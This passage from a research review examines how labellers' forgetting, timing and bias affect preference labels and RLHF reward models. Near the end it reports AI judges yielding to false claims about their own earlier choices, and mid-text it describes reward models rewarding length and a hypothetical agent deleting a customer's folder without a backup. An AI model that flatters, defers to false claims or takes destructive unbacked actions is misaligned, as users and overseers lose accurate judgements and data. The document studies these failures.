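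The assumption of random errors therefore looks weaker than the assumption of exponential forgetting. The best evidence for random errors comes from Schneider and colleagues, who found that short delays mainly added random error to participants' reports. Over a whole day, however, the observed errors are mostly biased. People report too little sitting, overstate how long they walked and leave out ordinary work.

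### An experiment that could settle the shape

None of these studies asked the same people about comparable events after different delays, with everything else held constant. An experiment that did would need a record of what happened. Motion sensors aren't enough, as the tightrope walker showed, so participants would have to wear a camera for at least part of the day.

The researchers would pick moments at random from this record and randomly assign each one a delay, such as five minutes, one hour, six hours, half a day, one day or three days. Fitting a forgetting curve takes at least three delays, according to *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, and telling similar curves apart takes more. Only some of the half-day delays should include a night's sleep. The researchers should ask about each moment only once, because answering may strengthen the memory. Participants should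 name the activity and its starting time separately, and the researchers should count unanswered questions instead of dropping them.

Each participant would need to answer enough questions to fit a separate curve for them, because averaging over people can turn exponential curves into power curves. That number need not be large. Suppose retention is 37% after half a day and people who forget guess among six activities. After three days, 17% of answers would be correct under an exponential curve and 41% under a power curve with α at 0.13. With 50 questions at that delay, one participant would get about eight right under the exponential curve and about 20 under the power curve.

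Guesses from habit would distort this calculation by making old answers look more accurate than memory alone would. Before the experiment, each participant could write down what they normally do at every hour of the week. The researchers could then analyse separately the moments when the camera showed the participant doing something else. If accuracy on those moments fell towards zero while overall accuracy stayed high, the long tail would come from routine, and a phone should give old answers the least weight when they describe an ordinary day.

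## Can a labeller's reliability be estimated from timing?

Even if psychologists settled the shape of the forgetting curve, a phone would still have to estimate how fast its user forgets, because the same ten-hour delay may erase most of one person's memories of the morning and hardly affect another's.

### Twenty test questions

The most direct way to measure memory strength is to ask people about events for which the researchers already have the answer. Suppose a phone asks its owner 20 such questions, each a quarter of a day after the event, and the owner gets 14 right. Retention at that delay is then about 0.7, and solving the usual formula for memory strength gives

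s = −t / ln R = −0.25 / ln 0.7 ≈ 0.7 days

With only 20 answers, luck has a large influence. The standard error of the 0.7 is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10. One standard error either way puts retention between 0.60 and 0.80 and memory strength between about 0.5 and 1.1 days. Two standard errors widen the range for memory strength to 0.4–2.5 days.

A rough estimate of memory strength may be good enough for choosing questions but too rough for deciding how much an old answer should count in training. In the earlier example with three events, EMMA would ask about the afternoon for any memory strength between 0.43 and 1.34 days, so values of 0.5 and 1.1 days lead to the same question. But the chance that the owner still remembers the morning event is 30% at 0.5 days and 58% at 1.1.

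Lucky guesses make the estimate too high. If the owner guesses among six activities after forgetting, a score of 70% correct implies a retention of 64% and a memory strength of 0.56 days. If the owner guesses between only two, the same score implies a retention of 40% and a memory strength of 0.27 days.

The 20 questions would also use a third of a 60-query budget without adding any new labels. Train tickets or calendar entries could supply some of the correct answers, but people may remember a booked journey better than an unplanned walk. The phone could instead show the question during an event and again six hours later. The first answer would be both a useful label and a check on the second, but giving it would probably make the event easier to remember. Esna Ashari and colleagues planned to use cognitive assessments, which wouldn't use any of the query budget, but a memory test score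 may be a poor guide to how well someone remembers bus rides.

### Pooling data from many people

Language-learning apps have a similar problem and far more data. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, developed half-life regression to predict when users of the app Duolingo would forget a word:

p = 2^(−Δ/h), with h = 2^(θ·x)

p is the probability that the learner recalls the word, Δ is the time since they last practised it, and h is the half-life, the time p takes to fall to 50%. This is the same exponential curve as before, with h equal to about 0.69 × s. The list x describes the learner's history with the word, such as how often they got it right or wrong, and θ holds a weight for each entry. The program fits these weights to everyone's data, so it can predict recall for someone who has answered only a few questions.

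For example, suppose each right answer has a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of −1. A learner with three right answers and one wrong answer then has a half-life of 2² = 4 days, and a 71% chance of recalling the word after two days. The Leitner system, an older flashcard method, in effect uses these fixed weights.

Settles and Meeder trained and tested their model on 12.9 million records of practice sessions. Its predicted recall rates were off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the Leitner system and 0.175 for a constant guess of 0.859, the average recall rate. The result is less impressive than these comparisons suggest, because learners recalled most words, and a program that always predicted perfect recall would have been off by only about 0.141.

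The model was also poor at predicting which words people would forget. It ranked a recalled word above a forgotten one 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A labelling system needs this kind of ranking to decide which answers to treat as unreliable.

Giving each word its own difficulty weight hardly improved Duolingo's predictions. It also annoyed some students, because certain words seemed to fade no matter how much they practised. When Duolingo removed these weights in an experiment with 3.3 million students, the share who came back the next day rose by 12%. A labelling system that learned a separate forgetting rate for every category could overfit in the same way, and it would have much less data.

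*Optimizing Human Learning* (2017) changes how each success or failure affects the forgetting rate. It reports that exponential and power curves both predict Duolingo data about as well as the original model, so even a dataset this large may not be enough to show which curve is right. *Adaptive Forgetting Curves for Spaced Repetition Language Learning* (2020) also builds on half-life regression. All of this work concerns learners, and there seem to be no published tests of half-life regression on data labellers.

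The method would probably suit class gaps better than recall delays. A labeller who keeps meeting posts about affected individuals builds a history with that category, much as a learner does with a word. But this morning's bus ride happened only once, so the model would have to rely on other information, such as how long the ride was or whether it was unusual. The closest equivalent for labellers is the S-shaped curve that Pandey and colleagues fitted to their crowd workers' errors, which has the same values for everyone.

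### Tracking accuracy as it changes

A system can also track a labeller's accuracy without modelling memory. Herde and colleagues allow for this in their formal description of active learning by letting the probability of each answer change over time, for instance as the labeller gets tired.

In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) showed how to estimate a labeller's accuracy as it changes over time. They assume that accuracy at each step equals the previous accuracy plus a small random change. Their program keeps many possible values and updates the probability of each one after every answer.

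Suppose the program assigns equal probability to a labeller being 90% accurate and 60% accurate, and the labeller then contradicts a label on which several others agree. If the others are right, a labeller with 60% accuracy is four times as likely to contradict them as one with 90%. The probability of the lower accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 80%. The program uses these estimates to select the labeller for the next question.

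Donmez and colleagues tested the method with simulated labellers. It needs several people to label the same items, so it can't be used on a phone with one owner. It also handles gradual changes in accuracy, such as those caused by fatigue, better than changes caused by recall delay. If the owner answers a question about five minutes ago and then one about this morning, accuracy may drop sharply between the two. A method that assumes small changes would miss the drop unless it also took each question's delay into account.

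### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can also give a labeller the same items again, weeks or months later, and measure how often the new labels match the old ones. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) recommend this check in *Consistency is Key* and found that researchers who work on language data rarely report it.

The results vary widely with the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents that repeat the same phrases. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the new labels matched the earlier ones 99.30% of the time for word classes, 99.65% for grammatical relations, and 100% for which word each word depended on. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit, because stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

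Labels that require more interpretation can be less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment with one of seven functions in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence of functions but started it one step apart, so the changes weren't random.

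If a question has only one right answer, two different answers prove that at least one is wrong. Two matching answers prove much less. Suppose there are two categories and a labeller makes random, independent errors with probability e. The two answers then match with probability

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 82% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. But the forgetful owner who was asked three times about the same trip doesn't give independent answers. That owner was right 70% of the time. If they guess afresh each time they're asked about a trip they've forgotten, two of their answers also match 70% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 18% when the true rate is 30%. If they remember and repeat their first guess, their answers always match, and the formula gives zero.

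A changed answer can also be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after a long labelling task. Someone who learns the categories properly during the task will contradict some of their earlier labels, and a system that rewards consistency would penalise them for this.

Removing inconsistent labellers can change a dataset considerably. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two datasets of human feedback used to train AI models. Excluding highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, though this does not show that the remaining labellers were right.

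### What a slow decision means

When someone chooses between two options, the time they take may show how close the choice was. Psychologists often describe such choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two limits, +a or −a. The evidence drifts towards the better option at an average rate μ, which is the difference in value between the options. If μ is large, the person decides quickly. If it is zero, the total wanders until it happens to reach a limit. The model gives

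probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

average decision time = (a/μ) × tanh(aμ)

A higher a means a more cautious person, who takes longer but chooses more consistently.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this model to learn people's preferences from their choices and decision times. They count the first option as +1 and the second as −1, then estimate the strength of a preference by dividing the average choice by the average decision time. If someone picks the first option nine times out of ten, the average choice is 0.8. An average decision time of one second then gives a strength of 0.8, and half a second gives 1.6.

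*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) calculates how much decision times help. The table applies the paper's formulas to repeated choices between the same two options, with *a* = 1. The last two columns show how many choices it takes to estimate μ to a given precision, relative to the number it takes when the two options are equally good.

| Preference strength (μ) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time | Choices needed without times | Choices needed with times |
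|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 seconds | 14 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 seconds | 746 | 4.0 |

Decision times can show whether a person's preference is strong or very strong, which choices can't because the person almost always picks the same option in both cases. Decision times fall by about half as the preference strength μ rises from 2 to 4.

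To test their method, Li and colleagues fitted the model to three datasets in which 42, 31 and 39 people chose between foods, then simulated new choices and decision times. For the same total response time, the algorithm was better at finding each simulated person's favourite option when it used decision times. The times helped mainly when preferences were strong.

Sawarni and colleagues trained a neural network to predict preferences between AI-generated images. It made smaller errors when they trained it on response times as well as choices. However, they had simulated both the times and the choices with the model that their method assumes, as with EMMA's simulated labellers.

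Even if the model is right, decision time can't identify individual errors. When someone chooses repeatedly between the same two options, the model predicts that wrong choices take as long on average as right ones. A slow answer still suggests that the question was hard for that person, and people make more errors on hard questions.

It is also unclear how well the model describes memory for events. Presotto and colleagues' volunteers were slower and less accurate when a question came just after an activity, which fits the idea that slow answers are less reliable. But an owner who knows they have forgotten may tap any answer at once, and one who remembers the morning well may take time to work out where they were at 8:10.

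### Waiting is not deciding

Suppose a phone sends a question at 6:10 p.m., and its owner opens the question at 9:10 p.m. and answers eight seconds later. The three-hour wait adds to the recall delay but isn't evidence of how hard the decision was. The eight seconds might be, but they also include the time spent reading the question and tapping the screen.

Li and colleagues call this extra time non-decision time. In their three datasets, it averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds, and their algorithm worked about as well when they didn't subtract it. Short, fairly constant delays may therefore matter little, but a three-hour wait would hide a difference of a few seconds. With long texts, reading time also varies from one question to the next.

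A labelling system should therefore record when the person opens a question as well as when they answer it. The time between the two may still include a break, such as putting the phone down to talk to someone. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* leaves out times under one minute, which suggest a skipped text, and over 20 minutes, which suggest a break, but these cutoffs won't catch a two-minute interruption.

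Schneider and colleagues found that people delay more answers when they are active. A system that uses lateness to judge reliability could therefore also rate people who are walking as less reliable than people at a desk.

### Timing compared with agreement

Real labelling data give little support to the idea that quick answers are careless. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that students labelled tweets at almost the same speed whether or not their labels matched. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. But the largest increase in speed came while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off. Tiredness can affect labels without making people faster or slower. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a person's state distort their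 labels in a consistent direction.

The time between different students' labels predicted agreement much better. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, 0.80 for gaps between one minute and one day, and 0.65 for longer gaps. This isn't evidence of forgetting, because each student had the tweet on the screen. The later batches had the longest gaps and also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. Students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together, and although they couldn't see each other's labels, they might have talked about them.

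*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared timing with agreement more directly. Its method ranks each person's choices from fastest to slowest, then trains a model to predict larger differences in value for the faster ones. Comparing people only with themselves prevents a slow reader from looking indecisive. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary training to reach the same performance.

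With real response times, this advantage disappeared. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared AI-written answers, with four labels for each comparison. Response times were not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. The researchers suspect this was because workers also had to explain their choices and rate the strength of their preferences, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice itself. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four labels agreed raised the model's score on a separate test by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training.

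Agreement is therefore the better guide when several people label each item, but timing requires no extra labels. Agreement also can't be measured when a phone's owner is the only person who can answer, and it can't separate strong preferences from very strong ones. With the values in the table, four people with the same preference would all choose the better option 93% of the time if μ is 2 and 99.9% of the time if μ is 4, while their decision times would differ by a factor of two. Timing is most likely to help in such cases, provided the system compares similar questions answered by the same person and records only the time spent on the choice.

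Researchers could test whether timing indicates reliability by checking if people's slow answers to test questions are less accurate than their fast ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%, they would need about 200 fast answers and 200 slow ones. A crowdsourcing platform could collect that many in a day, but a phone limited to 60 questions could not.

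## Does this apply to models trained on human preferences?

Many chatbots and some robots learn from preference labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs, such as two answers to one question or two video clips of a robot, and a reward model learns from their choices to score every output. The policy, which is the program that produces the outputs, then learns to earn high scores. The reward model usually assumes

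probability of choosing A over B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ again turns a difference into a probability. With scores of 2 and 1, people should choose A 73% of the time. If a labeller picks B because they have forgotten the best part of A, training lowers A's score all the same.

### What the labeller has to remember

When two short answers appear side by side on the screen, labellers have almost nothing to remember, because they can look back at anything they forget. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 crowd workers had to move the mouse over it to read it. The question and both answers came to 356 words on average. In 54% of trials, workers went back to a part they had already left, most often the answer they went on to choose.

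Labellers rely more on memory when the material is long or no longer visible, as when a robot clip has ended. A conversation may run to forty turns, and someone who rates it afterwards may recall only a few of them. An AI agent's record of its work can take half an hour to read, so the labeller decides half an hour after reading the first steps. Labellers can also forget parts of the guidelines if they read them on Monday and apply them on Thursday.

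Some evidence suggests that labellers' standards change between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), people labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, marking some as "annoying". One labeller used that label for 5.6% of one group of items in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. The labeller may have forgotten their earlier standard or grown less patient with antithesis.

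Asking labellers to compare two answers gives some protection against shifts in their standards, because a stricter standard applies to both answers and its effect largely cancels out. The error doesn't cancel out if the labeller has forgotten a specific rule, for instance that a false medical claim is worse than clumsy wording.

Ratings given after a session may differ from those given during it. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), four people talked with a robot and rated their enjoyment after every turn. Their ratings averaged 3.92 during the conversation and 4.50 after it. The language model that controlled the robot also rated enjoyment higher afterwards (4.50, up from 4.29), so fading human memory may not be the whole explanation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a model with separate weights for the first,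 middle and last parts of a chatbot conversation predicted people's mood better than one that weighted every part equally. People don't seem to average over the whole conversation, but this doesn't prove that they forgot any of it.

### A simulated teacher who favours the end

The best-known attempt to build such forgetting into preference labels comes from robotics. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wanted to test learning algorithms without paying people to watch thousands of clips. They wrote a program that compares clips by their true reward, which the researchers know, and gave it several human weaknesses, one at a time:

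- The stochastic teacher chooses at random, with better odds for the better clip.
- The mistake teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skip teacher refuses to choose when both clips are bad.
- The equal teacher declares a tie when the clips are about equally good.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, as a person might who remembers it best.

The myopic teacher scores a clip of H steps by

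weighted reward = Σ γ^(H − t) × rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is 0.9. The last step has a weight of 1 and the one before it 0.9. In a clip of 50 steps, the first step has a weight of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006. This is the usual forgetting formula in another notation, with a memory strength of 9.5 steps.

| Part of the clip | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–10 | 1% |
| Steps 11–20 | 3% |
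| Steps 21–30 | 8% |
| Steps 31–40 | 23% |
| Steps 41–50 | 65% |

Suppose one robot walks well for 40 steps and then falls, while another lies on the ground for 40 steps and then walks for ten. If every good step earns one point, the first robot scores 40 and the second scores 10. The myopic teacher scores them 3.4 and 6.5, so it prefers the second robot every time.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Both algorithms did fairly well with the skip and equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, these teachers were even more useful than one who always picked the better clip. Both algorithms often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Softening the labels during training, a common remedy for label errors, hardly helped.

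The researchers don't name the myopic teacher among the harmful ones, and it might plausibly do little damage. If clips start at arbitrary points in a robot's behaviour, a stumble that comes early in one clip comes late in another. The teacher ignores the early stumble and punishes the late one, so the myopia acts much like random noise, and on average the reward model still learns that stumbling is bad, but more slowly.

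That would not hold for a conversation or a complete task, because some things nearly always happen at the same point. For example, an agent checks for backups near the start and writes its summary at the end, so a labeller who favours the end will consistently undervalue the backup check.

### When people compare the clips

Researchers still rely on simulated teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses B-Pref's scheme to add errors, changing 16% or 28% of the labels. But some newer studies also use real people, and the results vary widely.

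*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a scripted teacher with human teachers on seven sets of simulated robot data. The average score was 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. Most of that gap came from one walking robot, whose score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 with human labels, while a hopping robot scored slightly higher. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts chose the worse clip 12.8% of the time when they compared pairs, and 10.8% of the time with an interface that let them compare groups.

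Labels for a simulated robot hand look far worse. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's choices contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. A labeller who forgot everything and guessed at random would contradict it only 50% of the time. Unless chance explains the excess, these labellers were consistently judging by something other than the reward.

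The labellers weren't necessarily wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that in some comparisons most labellers preferred the clip with the lower total reward, even though the interface displayed the totals. A movement can score well and still look clumsy. Attention to the end of a clip can also be sensible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices depend on where a clip starts and ends, independently of the reward earned in between. A labeller who prefers the robot that finishes next to its goal may be thinking about what will happen next rather than forgetting what happened before. A reward model that treats this foresight as forgetting would correct for an error the labeller didn't make.

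### How much wrong preferences hurt language models

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the harm from labelling errors by adding them on purpose. They treated a large reward model as the source of correct preferences, flipped between 5% and 50% of its labels, and used the resulting labels to train a small language model to summarise posts and answer questions. They then counted how often the small model's output scored higher than it had before this training.

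When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of the labels were wrong. The number of extra labels needed to make up for random errors follows much the same pattern, rising faster at higher error rates.

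Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error and found them about equally harmful. In one, every pair was equally likely to be mislabelled, while in the other two, close pairs were more likely to be mislabelled than clear ones. But none of the three consistently favoured one kind of answer, so we can't infer from this result whether forgetting the start of a conversation is as harmless as an accidental click. Gao and colleagues left out B-Pref's myopic teacher because they thought people don't usually judge a text by its last part.

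Errors that always affect the same pairs can be much worse. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. The table shows how often the smaller of two reward models ranked a test pair differently after Wu flipped some of the training labels.

| Labels flipped | Test pairs with a changed ranking |
|---|---|
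| 10%, chosen at random | 11% |
| 30%, chosen at random | 20% |
| The 30% of pairs with the clearest difference | 23% |
| The 30% of pairs with the smallest difference | 40% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 44% |

Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did nearly as much damage as randomising all the labels. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results, because in their experiments a close pair was still more likely to get the right label than the wrong one, whereas Wu mislabelled every close pair. Real labellers probably fall between the two, since they may be close to guessing on such pairs without being wrong every time.

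The usual check, accuracy on test pairs, would not have revealed much of this harm. The reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped at random. Wu also had a language model write 64 answers to each question and used the reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on random labels picked answers no better than chance, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

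Even random errors slowed learning and made the reward model rely more on an answer's length as the evidence about quality got weaker. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with correct labels and 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped.

Nobody knows how many real preference labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, and notes that people disagree more about ambiguous questions. When other people judged the same pairs, they agreed with the recorded labels only slightly more often than chance, 59% of the time in de Langis and colleagues' study and 56% in Wu's. But some of this is honest disagreement about taste, which would remain even if labellers remembered everything.

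Wu's experiment with 50 people bears more directly on memory. After choosing between two answers, participants sometimes had to explain their choice on a new page, which took less than a second to appear. On 200 of these pages, Wu secretly replaced the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap only 9% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. Evidently, people remember poorly which text they preferred once the pair is off the screen, or are reluctant to object. An ordinary labelling platform records the choice while both answers are visible and doesn't swap them afterwards, so the result doesn't imply that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

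### Long texts and agents' records

If memory is a serious problem, it should be easiest to see when people judge long records. Several recent studies asked people to review the complete history of an AI agent's work on a computer or phone. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students had the full list of actions and the screenshots. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), reviewers could also replay a video. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had 22 students look for the step at which a failed attempt first went wrong, and gave them AI-written summaries to help them navigate the record.

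| Study | Question | Agreement between labellers |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Did the agent complete the task? | 89–99% |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Did the agent succeed? | 88% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Which role was responsible for the failure? | 66% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Which step caused it? | 40% |

People therefore agree well about whether an agent succeeded, even after a long record, but poorly about where it went wrong. In 38% of the pairs of answers about the faulty step, the two steps were more than 20 apart. Forgetting may contribute, but the labellers could look back at any time, and two people who remember a record perfectly can still disagree about which of several errors was decisive. Training methods that reward or punish individual steps require people to locate the error, whereas a label for the whole record only requires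 them to judge whether the agent succeeded.

Length alone doesn't seem to make people disagree. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found little connection between a text's length and how much labellers differed about its subjectivity. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts comparing long research answers agreed less when the systems were close in quality. Agreement also depends on the question. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), agreement about long texts was 0.78 for content, 0.64 for style and 0.40 for which version would be most useful to edit.

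However, if all the labellers forget the first half of a record, they may agree perfectly and all be wrong. A direct test would put the same mistake near the start of some records and near the end of others, then compare how often labellers mark the agent down for it. No one seems to have published results from such a test on preference labels.

For short answers, de Langis and colleagues found the opposite pattern to that of B-Pref's myopic teacher. Workers rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. They often decided halfway through. Labellers could therefore fail to penalise a false claim in the last paragraph because they never read it, rather than because they forgot it.

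Labellers can also change during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows crowd workers who each labelled 200 images. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but one worker, chosen as an extreme case, was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Comparisons again offer some protection if the platform puts each answer on the left or right at random, because a tired labeller who always clicks on the left then makes errors that favour neither kind of answer. Abdulmumin and colleagues' students had no such safeguard. Their runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to as many as 1.9 tweets, and repeating "negative" always biases the data towards that label.

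### Lost data and wrong goals

Forgetting can damage labels in two different ways, depending on what labellers do when they can't remember. Suppose they compare two agents that tidied a customer's files. The careless agent deleted a folder early on without a backup but finished with an elegant summary, while the careful agent deleted nothing and wrote a plain summary. Labellers who remember the deletion choose the careful agent, but those who have forgotten it either guess or judge by the summaries.

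| Chance of remembering the deletion | Careful agent wins if the others guess | Careful agent wins if the others go by the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% |

If labellers guess when they forget, the careful agent still wins most comparisons, however bad their memories are, as long as they sometimes remember. Worse memory only increases the number of labels needed. If labellers remember 40% of the time, about six times as many labels are needed as with perfect memory.

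If labellers who forget go by the summary, the outcome depends on whether more than half of all labellers remember. If only 40% do, a majority of 101 independent comparisons would favour the careless agent 98% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 would be practically certain to. More data therefore makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. The policy then learns to write elegant summaries and isn't rewarded for making backups.

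*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the same distinction for labellers under stress. It adds that collecting more data does not remove a lasting bias, even when labellers' states are independent of each other. The paper proposes a way to test this but reports no measurements.

Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences, which record how much better one answer is than another. Shifting the grades systematically left accuracy on a standard test between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for unshifted grades. Random errors did more harm. A shift probably preserves most of the information about which answers are better. A consistent error changes the training goal when it is tied to something the policy can produce more of, such as strong endings, vivid examples or length.

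In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts tended to choose the answers that the researchers had designed to be better. Those answers were also longer, and about two thirds of this tendency was associated with length, so the experts may have been responding to quality, length or both.

### When the assumed labeller is wrong

A reward model built on the assumption that people weigh every step equally misrepresents a forgetful labeller. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much such a mistake matters. The paper covers demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and a program infers what the person wanted, but the same question applies to comparisons.

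The first result is discouraging. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the program assumes but wants something very different from what it infers. But the example is contrived, since this person has to deviate from the assumed behaviour at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data.

The second result is more hopeful. Under certain conditions,

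average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The error on the right measures how much the person's real choices differ from the assumed ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations they meet. The constant c is larger when behaviour gives clearer evidence about what the person wants. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the limit. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't lower the limit.

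The main condition is roughly that people never become less likely to choose something when it becomes more valuable to them. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this fails, but many natural biases satisfy it. In their simulations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. They also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The inferred goal steadily improved as the assumed player became more like the real ones.

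One of the biases simulated in *Human irrationality* (2021) is also called myopia, but there it means caring too little about future rewards, whereas B-Pref's myopic teacher gives too little weight to the past. The paper finds that treating people who plan only a few steps ahead as ordinary noisy decision makers leads to poor inferences, and that using the wrong model does far more harm than the irrationality itself.

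This suggests a remedy for labellers who favour the end. If researchers knew that a labeller's weights fell by 10% with each step back from the end, they could build those weights into the reward model and stop crediting or blaming the wrong steps. The correction can't restore what the labeller forgot. The first of 50 steps would still affect the choice about 175 times less than the last, so learning about early behaviour would take a great many comparisons. But researchers can do something about that shortage of data once they know about the bias, which they may otherwise not even notice.

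It may also be possible to train labellers to judge differently. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people learned to judge clips by how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Their labels led to nearly optimal behaviour more often than labels from people without this training. Teaching people to add up the rewards worked less well, so instruction doesn't always help.

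### How much carries over

The argument for applying the wearable-sensor research to preferences is that both involve the same problems. A model may learn from a faded memory as if it were reliable, and consistent errors matter most. A commuter who reports their usual bus ride and a labeller who judges a conversation by its pleasant ending are both filling a gap in memory with something plausible.

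But the methods don't transfer well to preference labelling. EMMA avoids old events because nobody can replay this morning's walk to the station, whereas a labelling platform can replay a clip or leave a conversation on the screen. The platform also controls when people answer, so it can avoid delays of ten hours. *JudgmentBench*'s experts typically took about two minutes per comparison. With a memory strength of half a day, they would retain 99.7% over that time.

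For longer records, the choice of forgetting curve matters again. The labellers in *Counsel* (2026), who checked an AI judge's comments on agents' work, needed 20 to 30 minutes per record. After half an hour, the same exponential curve gives 96% retention, while Ebbinghaus's equation gives 53%. Using his equation this way again treats savings as retention, and 53% is surely too low for a meaningful record. These labellers also had the whole record on screen beside their answers.

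Labellers in a hurry may not look back. Suppose a second reading doubles the work but raises the chance of remembering the important details from 60% to 90%. If forgetful labellers guess, each label is then as useful as 2.25 labels from a single reading, which only slightly outweighs the extra work. If they judge by the ending, the second reading helps far more, because it can also stop the reward model from learning the wrong preferences. Detailed checklists, another way to make people consider every part, are less promising. *JudgmentBench*'s experts took 4.7 minutes with a checklist and were worse at identifying the better answers than when they simply compared them.

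An AI model can also do the judging, which removes human forgetting. In *iOSWorld* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people 89% of the time about whether a phone agent had completed its task, about as often as people agree with each other in similar studies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) had a Claude model read each of 96 agent records in full before writing anything. Only 38 of the resulting analyses were marked high confidence.

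AI judges have weaknesses too. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always objected. When the conversation left out the model's reasons for its choice, however, one model's rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead suggested that they reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. These models were older than today's best, and neither failure is forgetting in the human sense, because the models could still see the answers. An AI judge trained on human comparisons may also have learned people's preference for long answers and good endings, which rereading the record wouldn't correct.
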